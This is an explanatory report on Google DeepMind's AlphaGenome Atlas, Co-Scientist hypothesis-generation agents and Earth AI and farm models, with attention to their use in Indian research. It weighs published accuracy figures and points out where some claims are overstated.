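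On 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind published predictions for every possible single-letter change in the human genome. There are about nine billion such changes, because each of the genome's three billion letters can change into three others. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes a collection of one petabyte (a million gigabytes), more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold database. Academic researchers can look up a variant on a website for free, without programming or using their own computing resources.

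Variants have an average of about 27,000 predictions each, too many to read, so the atlas also gives each variant a single number, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. The score combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense, so it covers both non-coding and coding DNA. According to Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, a score of 10 puts a variant among the top 10% in the genome and a score of 30 among the top 0.1%. A breakdown shows how much of the score comes from splicing, gene expression or a change in the protein.

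The AVI score ranks variants by predicted impact, which differs from the chance of causing disease because a variant with a strong effect on one gene may still do a person no harm. The University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas, identifying genetic regions that could link to disease* nevertheless describes a higher score as a higher chance that the variant causes disease.

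Scientists at the Broad Institute, an American research centre, have had encouraging first results using the score on unsolved cases of rare disease. In a patient with severe epilepsy, it helped them find a variant in DNM1, a gene important for signalling between nerve cells. The model predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which adds 13 amino acids to a version of the protein found only in the brain. Earlier tests of the patient's blood were therefore very unlikely to show the change. Laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction.

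A test on cases that doctors had already solved gives some idea of how often the method works. The score placed the true cause among a patient's 50 highest-ranked variants in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD, an established ranking method.

Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at Exeter, used the atlas to search the genomes of 54,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database, for rare non-coding variants that affect protein levels in the blood. Sorting the variants by predicted effect gave him 22% more associations than the same analysis without the atlas. These early users worked with Google DeepMind and contributed to the project, so their results are not independent tests.

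Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's work on genomics, told reporters that the predictions work well for splicing and promoters but can miss effects in enhancers. He said they are less accurate overall than AlphaFold's. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* calls the atlas "far less accurate" than the AlphaFold database. The article also quotes Jonathan Sebat, a geneticist in San Diego, who expects to save a good deal of work because his laboratory can now look up what it used to compute.

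### The possible value for Indian genetics

India has good reasons to want a tool like this. *A reference panel for linkage disequilibrium and genotype imputation using whole-genome sequencing*, based on the DNA of 2,680 people across India, describes more than 4,500 distinct population groups and many variants that do not occur elsewhere. Because many groups have long married among themselves, some otherwise rare variants, including harmful ones, have become common within them.

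Methods for predicting disease risk that were developed on Europeans often work less well in India, according to *The GenomeIndia Project*, an Indian Institute of Science page about the national genome-sequencing effort. ThePrint reports that studies of Indian genome data have so far concentrated on the 2% of DNA that codes for proteins. AlphaGenome is meant to predict the effects of mutations in the other 98%.

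Unlike methods that depend on large groups of patients, AlphaGenome works from a DNA sequence, so it can score a variant found in a single Indian community just as it scores one that is common in Europe. Avsec and colleagues compared it with a widely used statistical method on variants linked to traits and diseases. Among the least common variants, AlphaGenome gave a direction of effect about four times as often. The atlas contains every possible single-letter change, including those that occur only in India. It also covers more than 100 million insertions and deletions, but these come from population databases such as UK Biobank and the American programme All of Us, so a deletion known only from an Indian community could easily be missing.

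A recent diabetes discovery shows where the model might help. In *Selection-guided discovery in South Asians implicates the MAPT locus in insulin resistance*, Pennarun, Banfalvi and colleagues (2026) studied South Asians in Britain and patients in Chennai, and narrowed a genetic signal down to two non-coding variants inside the gene MAPT. The version of the DNA linked to insulin resistance has a frequency of 6.1% in South Asians and 0.9% in Europeans, which helps to explain why largely European studies had not found it. HbA1c, the standard blood test for diabetes, may also underestimate the risk for people who carry it.

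How these variants act is unknown. AlphaGenome could predict whether either of them changes the activity or splicing of MAPT or a neighbouring gene, and in which tissues, which would help a laboratory choose its first experiment. The predictions would not be conclusive, because the atlas scores each change alone, while people inherit groups of neighbouring variants together, and these can interact. In the Edinburgh experiment, most of the 16 active pairs of variants had roughly the combined effect expected from each variant alone, but some did not.

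Searches found no published test of whether AlphaGenome is as accurate for South Asian variants as for others. The ancestries named in the *Nature* paper's tests are European, African and Yoruba (a West African people). Gene regulation works in basically the same way in all humans, so a large drop in accuracy seems unlikely for a single variant. The risk is greater for whole genomes, where differences from the reference genome add up.

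### What the partnership added

Indian academics could use AlphaGenome before the partnership, because its API had been free for non-commercial research since June 2025. On 28 January 2026, three weeks before the Indian announcement, Google DeepMind released the model's weights. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026), more than 3,000 scientists were using the API by then, making about a million requests a day. To download the weights, researchers need only log in to Hugging Face, fill in a form and accept the terms.

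AlphaGenome is only partly open source, although the headline says "open-sources". The program code has an open licence, but only non-commercial organisations such as universities may use the model's weights, and only for non-commercial work. The same terms apply to any version that a laboratory adapts with its own data, and to new models trained on AlphaGenome's predictions. Companies can use the model through Google Cloud, and Google DeepMind said in September that a commercial version of the atlas would follow there.

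These terms could conflict with ANRF's AI mission, which requires projects to release a model or dataset that anyone can reuse. A team that adapted AlphaGenome to Indian data could not let an Indian drug company use the result, so the model would probably not meet the requirement, though the team could still comply by publishing its data. A special licence for Indian researchers would have added something new, but Google did not announce one.

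A larger API allowance would also have helped. One person's genome differs from the reference at several million places, but the API rules allowed only a million variants per study when the GUANinE researchers ran their test. A laboratory with the weights can avoid the limit, but it needs suitable chips. At one second per variant, an H100 would take almost 12 days to process a million variants. For single-letter changes, the atlas removed most of this difficulty in September for academics in every country.

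Training and mentorship are therefore the most likely benefits of the partnership for AlphaGenome's users in India. It takes practice to choose the right tissue, interpret thousands of scores and know when not to trust them. Searches also found no Indian research groups that have published work with AlphaGenome, though some may well be using it. Google's February announcement included the number of Indian users for AlphaFold but not for AlphaGenome.

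## Co-Scientist: AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses

AlphaGenome only predicts what a stretch of DNA does. Co-Scientist is meant for an earlier stage of research, when a scientist has a problem but does not yet know which explanation or treatment is worth testing. The scientist describes the problem in ordinary language and, hours or days later, receives a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments.

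Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the system and its tests in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. They released the paper in February 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version on 19 May 2026. Most of them work at Google, and the others include scientists from the fields in which the system was tested. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0, which newer versions have since replaced, so the current product may perform better than the results below suggest.

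### From a research goal to a report

The paper's running example is a question about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. The scientist wants a new hypothesis about whether the disease could begin when phosphate groups attach to the nuclear pore complex, the gateway through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. The example only illustrates the process, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that it may contain errors.

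The scientist can add constraints, such as the methods available to a laboratory, and attach hundreds of earlier publications. Co-Scientist turns all this into a plan that describes a good answer. By default a hypothesis must fit the goal, be plausible, new and testable, and not enable harmful research.

A supervisor agent then divides the work among six kinds of specialised agent, all of them Gemini with different instructions and tools. The supervisor keeps statistics as the system runs and gives more computing time to the methods that are producing better hypotheses.

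The generation agent searches the web, reads articles and writes the first hypotheses. It can simulate a debate between experts, or build a hypothesis from a chain of smaller assumptions that a laboratory could test one by one. For ALS, the assumptions might be that the extra phosphate groups make a pore faulty, and that the faulty pore leaves proteins in the wrong part of the nerve cell.

The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review, without a web search, and discards hypotheses that are plainly wrong or not new. It then fully reviews the rest against the published literature. In its most thorough check, the agent lists a hypothesis's assumptions and judges each one separately. A false assumption rules the hypothesis out only if the central idea depends on it, and other errors can be corrected later. The agent also looks for puzzling earlier results that the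 hypothesis might explain, though it often finds none, as was the case for ALS.

Web search strongly affects how the reflection agent judges novelty. When the researchers gave it ideas that other scientists had already published, it scored them 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without a search and 2.38 with one. But the system relies on open-access literature, so it can miss an earlier discovery behind a paywall. It also seldom finds reports of failed experiments, because scientists often don't publish them.

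Next, the proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates, and the ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. The evolution agent works on the winners by looking up missing details, simplifying a hypothesis to make it easier to test, combining the best parts of several, or deliberately trying something different. It adds each revision as a new hypothesis and keeps the original, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea.

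The meta-review agent looks for patterns in all the reviews and debates. For example, a drug for ALS has to pass from the blood into the brain. If reviewers note in 90% of their reviews of a proposed drug that it cannot, the meta-review agent adds this check to their instructions for all later reviews. Gemini's weights don't change, so the system improves during a run only through such changes to its instructions.

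The cycle repeats until the supervisor ends the run. The meta-review agent then writes a report that describes promising directions, suggests experiments for each and names specialists who could review the ideas. The scientist can change the goal, criticise a hypothesis or add one of their own at any point before the report.

### The tournament and the Elo formula

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, a system developed for chess players. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. In each match, the agent compares two hypotheses and chooses the better one. Leading hypotheses go through a simulated debate of several turns, while weaker ones get a single comparison to save computing time. The agent tends to match similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly rated ones.

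Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the standard formula gives A's expected result:

expected result for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the actual result differs from the expected one. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

K is the step size, which sets how much one match can change a rating. A common value in chess is 32.

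Suppose a hypothesis rated 1200 meets one rated 1400. With a 200-point difference, the lower-rated hypothesis has a 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%, chance of winning. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and rises to 1224. Its opponent loses the same amount and falls to 1376. In a rematch, the lower-rated hypothesis would have a 29% chance. If it had lost the first match, as expected, it would have dropped by only about 8 points.

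A high rating means a hypothesis has won comparisons against others in its tournament. Each win moves points from the loser to the winner, so the average stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. If all the proposed explanations of a disease were wrong, one would still finish first with a high rating.

The ratings also depend on Gemini, which writes the hypotheses, reviews them and picks the winners, so an error it tends to miss could survive every stage. The researchers tested the reflection agent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the agent would score the right one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help sort a long list of hypotheses, but far too weak to replace an experiment.

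### What the ratings and the experts showed

Gottweis and colleagues examined 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, and divided each run into ten equal parts. The average rating of the best hypotheses rose from the first part to the last, so with more time the system produced hypotheses that it rated higher than its earlier ones. It is harder to tell whether the later hypotheses are also closer to the truth, because they draw on criticism from the same tournament that rates them.

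On 15 difficult goals set by seven biomedical experts, Co-Scientist eventually received higher ratings than the experts' own best guesses and five other AI models. The ratings again came from Co-Scientist's own tournament. Two of those models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek's R1, came fairly close with much less computing.

For 11 of those goals, experts ranked the answers of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) without knowing which system had written which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. However, if the experts allowed no ties, the other three models averaged about 2.55, so Co-Scientist's lead over their average was slight, about two places in total across the 11 goals. The experts gave Co-Scientist 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues consider these comparisons too small for reliable conclusions.

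### The biomedical tests

The laboratory results are better evidence, because the outcome of an experiment does not depend on how persuasive the hypothesis is. The researchers chose three problems. For two of them, scientists tested Co-Scientist's suggestions by experiment, and for the third, they compared its answer with a discovery they had already made.

| Problem | Human selection | Number tested | Result |
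|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia: known drugs | Oncologists chose from the 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 drugs | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia: drugs with no earlier evidence for this use | Experts chose from the system's ranked list | 3 drugs | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia: combinations | An expert clinician reviewed the proposals | 7 combinations in 2 cell lines | 5 worked better together in one line, 3 in the other |
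| Liver fibrosis | Experts chose from the top-ranked targets | 3 targets | Drugs for 2 reduced fibrosis |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Scientists set a question they had already answered | 1 question | The top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer |

Human experts took part in all of them. In the work on leukaemia combinations, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing candidates at the end. Experts spent a similar amount of time on each of the other two problems, not counting the experiments.

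#### Drugs for leukaemia

The first problem was to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. An approved drug already has a safety record, so doctors could use it for a second disease sooner than a new compound. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, then selected leukaemia for laboratory tests. They used four leukaemia cell lines, which are cells that laboratories grow continuously, and a line of non-leukaemic blood cells called TK6 for comparison.

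Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was the most impressive. A drug's IC50 is the concentration that halves the cells' growth, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Binimetinib's was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the leukaemia lines and much higher in TK6.

All three drugs had some earlier evidence behind them, so these successes were not a complete surprise. Binimetinib had even been tested in a clinical trial in leukaemia patients, where it did little for people who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. But when the researchers later asked which patients would suit the drug, the system picked frail people who had already had many treatments, because binimetinib interacts less with the antifungal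 medicines they often need. Gottweis and colleagues count this as a success, although the drug had done little for similar patients in the trial.

The second round was a stricter test of novelty. The researchers asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and gave it no human feedback. Of the three candidates that experts picked from its list, only KIRA6 had a clear effect. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Other scientists had already explored IRE1α as a target in leukaemia (Co-Scientist's own review included this), but not with KIRA6. KIRA6 is a research chemical that has not been approved as a medicine, so it lacks the existing safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

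The paper emphasises that KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia line, KG-1a, as against the TK6 control cells (an IC50 of 10 nanomolar against 180). Another leukaemia line, NOMO-1, was only slightly more sensitive than the control, at 144 nanomolar. HL-60 and MOLM-13 had IC50s of 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug harmed the control cells at lower doses than these leukaemia cells. These results make KIRA6 at best a lead for some kinds of leukaemia.

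The two drugs that failed, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on MOLM-13, the cell line that was also least sensitive to KIRA6. They might have had more effect on another line.

In the third round, the researchers tested five pairs and two triplets of drugs. A combination is synergistic if its effect is greater than expected from the drugs' separate effects. Five of the seven were synergistic in MOLM-13, three in KG-1a, and two in both, including palbociclib with selinexor. The number of possible combinations grows too quickly for any laboratory to test them all, so even a moderately good shortlist could save a lot of work.

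Four of the eight single drugs worked in at least some leukaemia cells. This result is hard to judge because the main paper has no comparison with drugs that the oncologists picked alone or drugs drawn at random from the same list. According to one caption in the paper, laboratory experiments verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, but that does not fit these results. Tests in cell lines are also only a first step, because a drug can kill cells in a dish and still fail in patients if too little of it reaches the tumour or if it harms healthy tissue.

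#### Targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to liver failure. A Stanford University team asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic modifiers might drive the scarring, and which drugs act on them. Epigenetic modifiers are proteins that change gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. Experts chose three of the top-ranked targets. The team then tested the drugs on organoids, small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue, and tracked the effects with live imaging.

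Drugs for two of the three targets clearly reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States to treat cancer. The organoids contain several kinds of human liver cell, so they resemble the diseased organ more closely than a single cell line does, but they are still very different from a patient.

Google Cloud's slide presentation *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) states that Co-Scientist identified three new modifiers and that experiments "validated these hypotheses". It leaves out that one of the three did not work.

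#### A mechanism of antimicrobial resistance

The third problem concerned capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), stretches of DNA that exploit phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. These islands can carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. They make their own protein shell but need a phage's tail to get into a new cell. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so finding the same islands in many species was puzzling.

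José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out how the islands spread so widely but had not yet published the explanation. The islands' shells can attach to tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets them infect different bacteria. The team gave Co-Scientist a short background and asked it to explain the spread. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands interact with a range of phage tails.

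This test involved no new experiment for Co-Scientist. It shows that the system can reach a correct and non-obvious answer, but success on a single question is not enough to estimate how often the system would be right.

### How much of the resistance answer was already published

The main objection is that Co-Scientist was given much of the answer. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the Imperial team had published a paper two years earlier about how these islands take phage tails in order to spread, and that the system received this paper. At the time, the researchers thought an island could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell, but they later found that it can also pick up tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may therefore have needed only to ignore a limit the researchers had assumed.

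Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published, but separately, and that the system's achievement was to put them together. This is a reasonable defence, since Co-Scientist is meant to join scattered findings and his own group took years to see how the same pieces fitted. The objection still weakens the paper's claim that the system reached the answer "independently" and with "only minimal background information". Going from the knowledge that these islands take tails to the idea that they take many kinds of tail is a much shorter step than the whole discovery.

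It also undermines the popular comparison, made in Google Cloud's presentation, between Co-Scientist's two days and the ten years of the original research. In those years the scientists discovered the islands, worked out that the islands use phage tails, and proved it with experiments. Co-Scientist started from their published results and did no experiments. A fairer comparison would count only the time the team spent looking for the right hypothesis once it had the same information, but nobody recorded that.

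### Outside assessments in 2026

Hongmin Li, a biologist in Tokyo, argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) that the main danger in AI-assisted science is "claim drift", in which a modest claim supported by the evidence gradually becomes a stronger, unsupported one. For systems like Co-Scientist, rankings and selected laboratory tests can support a hypothesis under the conditions tested, but they do not establish a treatment or a general biological mechanism. By this standard, the leukaemia results offer promising candidates, and the comparison of two days with ten years is a clear case of drift.

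Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that the published experiments with Co-Scientist are all biological, although Google says it will also work in physics. Most of the hypotheses are simple ones, that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. This matters for ANRF because it funds research in every field of science and engineering, and an Indian materials scientist has much less evidence that Co-Scientist will help than a cancer researcher does.

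Neither Li nor Ars Technica ran the system, and the measured results above come from Google and its collaborators. A more convincing test would give Co-Scientist, a cheaper AI model and a group of specialists a few dozen questions whose answers are known but unpublished, and report every answer, including the wrong ones.

### Who can use Co-Scientist, and at what price

For its first year, Co-Scientist was open mainly to research groups that Google had chosen. On the day of the *Nature* publication, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced that individual researchers would get access over the following weeks through a new experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. By then, scientists from more than 100 institutions had helped develop and test the system, and the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and Bayer's crop science business were trying a version for organisations. After testing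 whether people could misuse the system for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind added filters to flag unethical research goals.

Researchers apply for Hypothesis Generation through an online form, but applying does not guarantee access, according to Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*. Once accepted, they answer questions from an agent that helps them define their goal. They can then have up to three standard runs and one advanced run in progress at a time, and each may take several hours. The resulting report sorts the ideas by Elo rating and labels them "High Potential" or "Non-Viable". Google's usage policy (2026) describes the output as a starting point and makes users responsible for checking every claim, though a user could easily read "High Potential" as a prediction of success.

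The cost to an individual is unclear. Google's instructions do not list the price of a run, but they mention refunds of "AI credits" for failed runs, so at least some users pay with credits.

Organisations can use Co-Scientist through Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for workplaces (Google Cloud, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*). Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* lists it as a paid preview product. A Google Cloud (2026) price list for British public bodies gives $35 per user per month for the standard edition of Gemini Enterprise and $60 for the Plus edition. At the standard rate, a laboratory of ten people would pay at least $350 a month. That may not include Co-Scientist, which is missing from the published comparison of the editions. Google Cloud records how many tokens (pieces of text) each run uses but does not publish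 a price per run.

Indian researchers do not appear to have their own route to Hypothesis Generation. Google's instructions for the tool do not mention ANRF or reserve places for any country, so scientists in India apparently fill in the same form as those elsewhere. But scientists at the 17 American national laboratories have a special access programme, which Kohli and Lue announced in *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*, with Co-Scientist as its first tool.

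Since 30 June 2026, approved customers of the paid service have been able to store and process their Gemini Enterprise data in India, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* (2026). This may help Indian institutions that have to keep sensitive data in the country, but it is unclear from the release note whether the change covers Co-Scientist.

Indian laboratories could also build a similar system themselves. Gottweis and colleagues published the agents' instructions and an outline of the program, and they write that the design would work with other companies' models. DeepSeek R1, which did fairly well in their comparison, has weights that anyone can download. A laboratory's own version would suit the ANRF mission's open-source rule better than Google's service does, and it would not depend on Google keeping that service available. However, the laboratory would have to pay for the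 computing and test how well the design works with another model, because the published tests of Co-Scientist used only Gemini.

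## Earth AI and Google's weather and farm models

Earth AI, the third tool Google offered Indian researchers, is a collection of models that describe places using satellite images, data about people, and forecasts of weather and disasters. A Gemini agent can combine the models to answer a question. The farming and wind-power projects in the February announcement use related models, which Google supplies separately.

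### The models in the collection

*Earth AI*, a 2025 paper by Bell, Aides and colleagues at Google, describes the collection. Several of the models produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the data about a place. Similar places have similar lists. For example, a health researcher who has measured anaemia in 80 districts could train a small model to predict anaemia from those districts' embeddings, then use it to estimate anaemia in 20 more.

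The image models include one that matches satellite images with written descriptions and another that finds objects a user names in ordinary words. On DOTA, a standard set of aerial images, the object finder scored 31.8% on a measure that combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are correct. The general-purpose model Google built it from scored 13.8%. With 30 labelled examples of each kind of object, the object finder's score rose to 54.0%, so an Indian laboratory would probably do best to label some local images first. A separate model, AlphaEarth Foundations, combines a year of satellite images, radar and climate data into an embedding for each 10-metre square of land.

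Population Dynamics Foundations represents human populations by combining maps, weather, air quality, Google searches and data on how busy places are into one embedding for each postal code or similar area. The first version covered only the United States, and the current one covers 17 countries, including India. To test it, the researchers hid a fifth of the areas in each country and predicted four quantities for them. The average R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, was 0.90 for India, compared with 0.85 for all 17 countries and 0.63 for Nigeria.

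That is a good result, but the four quantities (elevation, night-time lights, population density and tree cover) are easy ones that have already been mapped. When the researchers predicted income per person in France from data on seven other European countries, R² was only 0.52. Testing the model on Indian health or income data would be more useful, especially in poor rural districts, where fewer people search Google and the model may have less data to learn from.

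The environmental models forecast weather up to 10 days ahead, river floods, and cyclones. The cyclone model produces 50 possible scenarios for a storm's path, strength, and size, up to 15 days ahead.

### An example: a cyclone approaching Odisha

Suppose a cyclone is crossing the Bay of Bengal in October, and a researcher asks the agent which districts of Odisha, a state on India's east coast, will have hurricane-force winds, how many people live there, and how much rice is still in the fields. The steps below follow Bell and colleagues' description of the agent and their demonstration with Hurricane Helene, which struck Florida in 2024.

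The agent splits the question into smaller tasks and chooses a tool for each. A weather sub-agent fetches the cyclone forecast and extracts the area where hurricane-force winds are predicted. The agent gets district boundaries from a location tool and calculates where they overlap with that area. A demographics sub-agent then looks up each district's population in Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics. If a step fails, the agent can try another source, with a web search as the fallback. It then writes an answer and marks the districts on a map. In the Florida demonstration, the agent found four counties with more than 20,000 people in the path of hurricane-force winds.

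The researcher would still have to interpret the answer. If 30 of the 50 versions of the storm bring hurricane-force winds to a district, the estimated chance of those winds is 60%, which is more useful to an emergency planner than a single outline. If the winds reach only part of the district, its total population overstates the number of people at risk. The flood model covers rivers, so the agent would need another source for the storm surge, which is the seawater that a cyclone drives ashore. In the Bay of Bengal, the surge is often the deadliest part of a cyclone.

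The question about rice is the hardest, because the agent's listed tools do not include Google's farm models. The agent could look for a land-use map in Earth Engine, Google's library of satellite data. To get predictions for individual fields, the researcher would have to use the separate farm API, and then write a program to add up the fields because the API does not calculate totals for an area. The total would probably be too low. *Farm-Level, In-Season Crop Identification for India* (Deshpande, Reehal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the crop model mapped 3.3 million hectares of crops in Odisha for the 2023 monsoon season, while official statistics give 4.7 million.

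### How Google tested Earth AI

Bell and colleagues compared the agent with ordinary Gemini models that could search the web, use Google Maps and run code. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Earth AI agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions that require looking up facts | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 50 questions that require analysis | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 9 disaster tasks | 0.87 | 0.38 | *Not tested* |

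A typical factual question was how many pharmacies there are in Portland, Maine. An analytical one was what the correlation is between temperature and elevation across Arizona's counties. Numerical answers within 10% of the correct value got full marks.

For the disaster tasks, an automatic grader checked whether each system had used suitable data and sensible steps, but not whether the forecasts came true. The average leaves out one of the original ten tasks, for which Gemini could not find the necessary statistics. Nine of the ten were about the United States and one was about the Philippines. The paper includes a question about which Indian cities have vulnerable people at high risk of flooding, but only as an example of what users might ask.

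The agent's lead comes at least partly from its data. Many of the tasks required a Google forecast that the ordinary Gemini models had no tool to fetch, so the comparison is weak evidence that the agent reasons better. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the questions around what the agent can do. They also found that its answers could change between runs. For example, its list of schools and shops damaged in the 2023 Maui wildfire depended on which areas the image model flagged in each run.

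Tests of the underlying models give better evidence of accuracy. Bell and colleagues predicted 20 official US measures of disaster risk and resilience in places left out of training. Combining AlphaEarth with the population model improved the predictions slightly, from an average R² of 0.54 for either model alone to 0.60. On 21 health measures, the combination scored 0.60, compared with 0.56 for the population model alone.

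Three days before Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, a model using Google's cyclone forecast would have predicted 2,575 damaged buildings in a sample where 2,496 were damaged, an error of 3%. But in a wider test on several hurricanes, the model found only 60% of the damaged buildings, and 43% of the buildings it flagged had no damage. Missed buildings and false alarms largely cancel out in a total, so a relief agency could use such a forecast to plan its budget, but not to decide which houses to visit.

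Some of Google's research partners have also tested the population model. A University of Oxford team used it to forecast dengue fever in Brazil; the disease is also common in India. Adding the model's embeddings to TimesFM, a Google forecasting model, raised R² from 0.46 to 0.66 for forecasts a year ahead. The gain was smaller, from 0.85 to 0.90, when the team combined several forecasting methods. Oxford had not published the study when Bell and colleagues reported these figures, and the study tested one model in the collection rather than the agent.

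### Finding India's fields

Google's farm models have been tested more in India than Earth AI has. The first, Agricultural Landscape Understanding (ALU), draws the boundaries of fields, trees, ponds and wells on satellite images detailed enough to show objects 30 centimetres across. Dua, Saxena and colleagues trained it on 1,119 image tiles with each feature outlined by hand (*Agricultural Landscape Understanding At Country-Scale*, 2024). The network labels every pixel and estimates which neighbouring pixels belong to the same field. A program then turns the groups of pixels into outlines and removes duplicates where images overlap.

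ALU missed only 7% of the fields in the test images, but about a third of the fields it drew matched none that people had outlined. Some of those may be real, because the annotators had about an hour for each image and may not have finished. The Telangana state government and TeamUp, a local start-up, found the field data 82% accurate in 19 villages. The main problems were inaccurate boundaries and single fields split into several, according to Dua, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *Smallholder Agricultural Landscape Understanding*.

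ALU missed 94% of the ponds and 92% of the wells in the test images, and 99% of the ponds it reported were wrong. The 2024 paper nevertheless counts 311,831 farm ponds across India and recommends the data for assessing farmers' access to water. Unless later versions are much better, the pond and well data need to be checked on the ground before anyone uses them for that purpose.

Researchers at IIT Bombay have used ALU's field boundaries to adjust old paper land maps in Maharashtra, a state in western India. The maps often do not line up with the fields that farmers cultivate today. The researchers' program shifts, rotates and gently bends the maps to fit ALU's outlines, while limiting changes to the area and shape of each plot. In most of the 128 villages where they ran it, nearly 60% of plots ended up within an average of five metres of the real field edges, close enough that the researchers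 expect farmers to settle the remaining differences themselves.

### Identifying the crops

The second farm model, Agricultural Monitoring and Event Detection (AMED), predicts which of 12 major crops is growing in each of ALU's fields. It first estimates sowing and harvest dates from a measure of greenness. A transformer network then uses a year of radar and optical satellite data for the field to predict the most likely crops. Deshpande and colleagues started with about 70,000 crop records surveyors had collected in seven states, but discarded more than half because the location or season did not match.

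The table shows AMED's accuracy 90 days into the season. Precision is the share of fields the model labels as a given crop that actually grow it. Recall is the share of fields growing that crop that the model labels correctly.

| Crop and season | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Winter wheat | 79% | 85% |
| Winter rice | 83% | 89% |
| Winter mustard | 74% | 72% |
| Monsoon rice | 89% | 81% |
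| Monsoon soybeans | 77% | 86% |
| Monsoon cotton | 68% | 82% |
| Monsoon corn | 50% | 22% |

The paper's summary gives higher figures, an "agreement" with national crop statistics of 94% in winter and 75% in the monsoon season. These are not the share of fields that AMED gets right. They are cosine similarities, which compare the proportions of different crops in two lists of areas:

similarity = sum of (predicted area × official area for each crop) ÷ (√(sum of squared predicted areas) × √(sum of squared official areas))

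If a state had 100 hectares of wheat and 100 of mustard, and the model confused the two in every field, the predicted totals would still be 100 and 100, so the similarity would be a perfect 1. The measure also ignores the total area. In West Bengal, AMED found 1.7 million hectares of monsoon crops where official statistics give 5.0 million, but the similarity was 0.97, presumably because rice dominates both lists.

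Accuracy also varies greatly between states. Monsoon similarity was 0.98 in Punjab, 0.87 in Telangana and 0.38 in Karnataka. Deshpande and colleagues partly blame crops that look alike from space and a shortage of examples. Clouds probably make the monsoon season harder too, since AMED estimates the sowing date from optical images.

### Who uses the farm models

*Scaling Agri Resilience* (Talekar, 2026) reports that two of these states have built the models into public systems. Telangana has added both to its agricultural data exchange, where other organisations use them to warn farmers about crop stress. Karnataka combines them with weather data to manage water across 2.6 million hectares of irrigated land. Karnataka's low monsoon score in the 2023-24 test is a reason for caution, although the state has other data and Google may have improved AMED since then.

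Terrastack, a start-up that began at IIT Bombay, uses the models to reconcile land records and estimate farm revenue, which can help farmers get loans. CarbonFarm uses ALU to monitor rice growing in 12 countries. Half of the fields that AMED labels as monsoon corn grow something else, and a wrong label could affect a farmer's chance of getting a loan, so a lender should not rely on one season's label. Google's *Understanding the data* recommends also checking the model's second most likely crop and treating any prediction with a confidence below 0.5 as weak.

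Talekar describes who uses the models and for what, but gives no measured effect on harvests, loans or farmers' incomes.

### What "up to 8%" better wind forecasts means

Power grids have to balance supply and demand continuously, and wind can drop within minutes. In India, such a drop can force grid operators to find as much backup power as a small city uses, according to Renewable Watch's *Ensuring Grid Stability* (2025). Regulators also fine producers for large forecasting errors.

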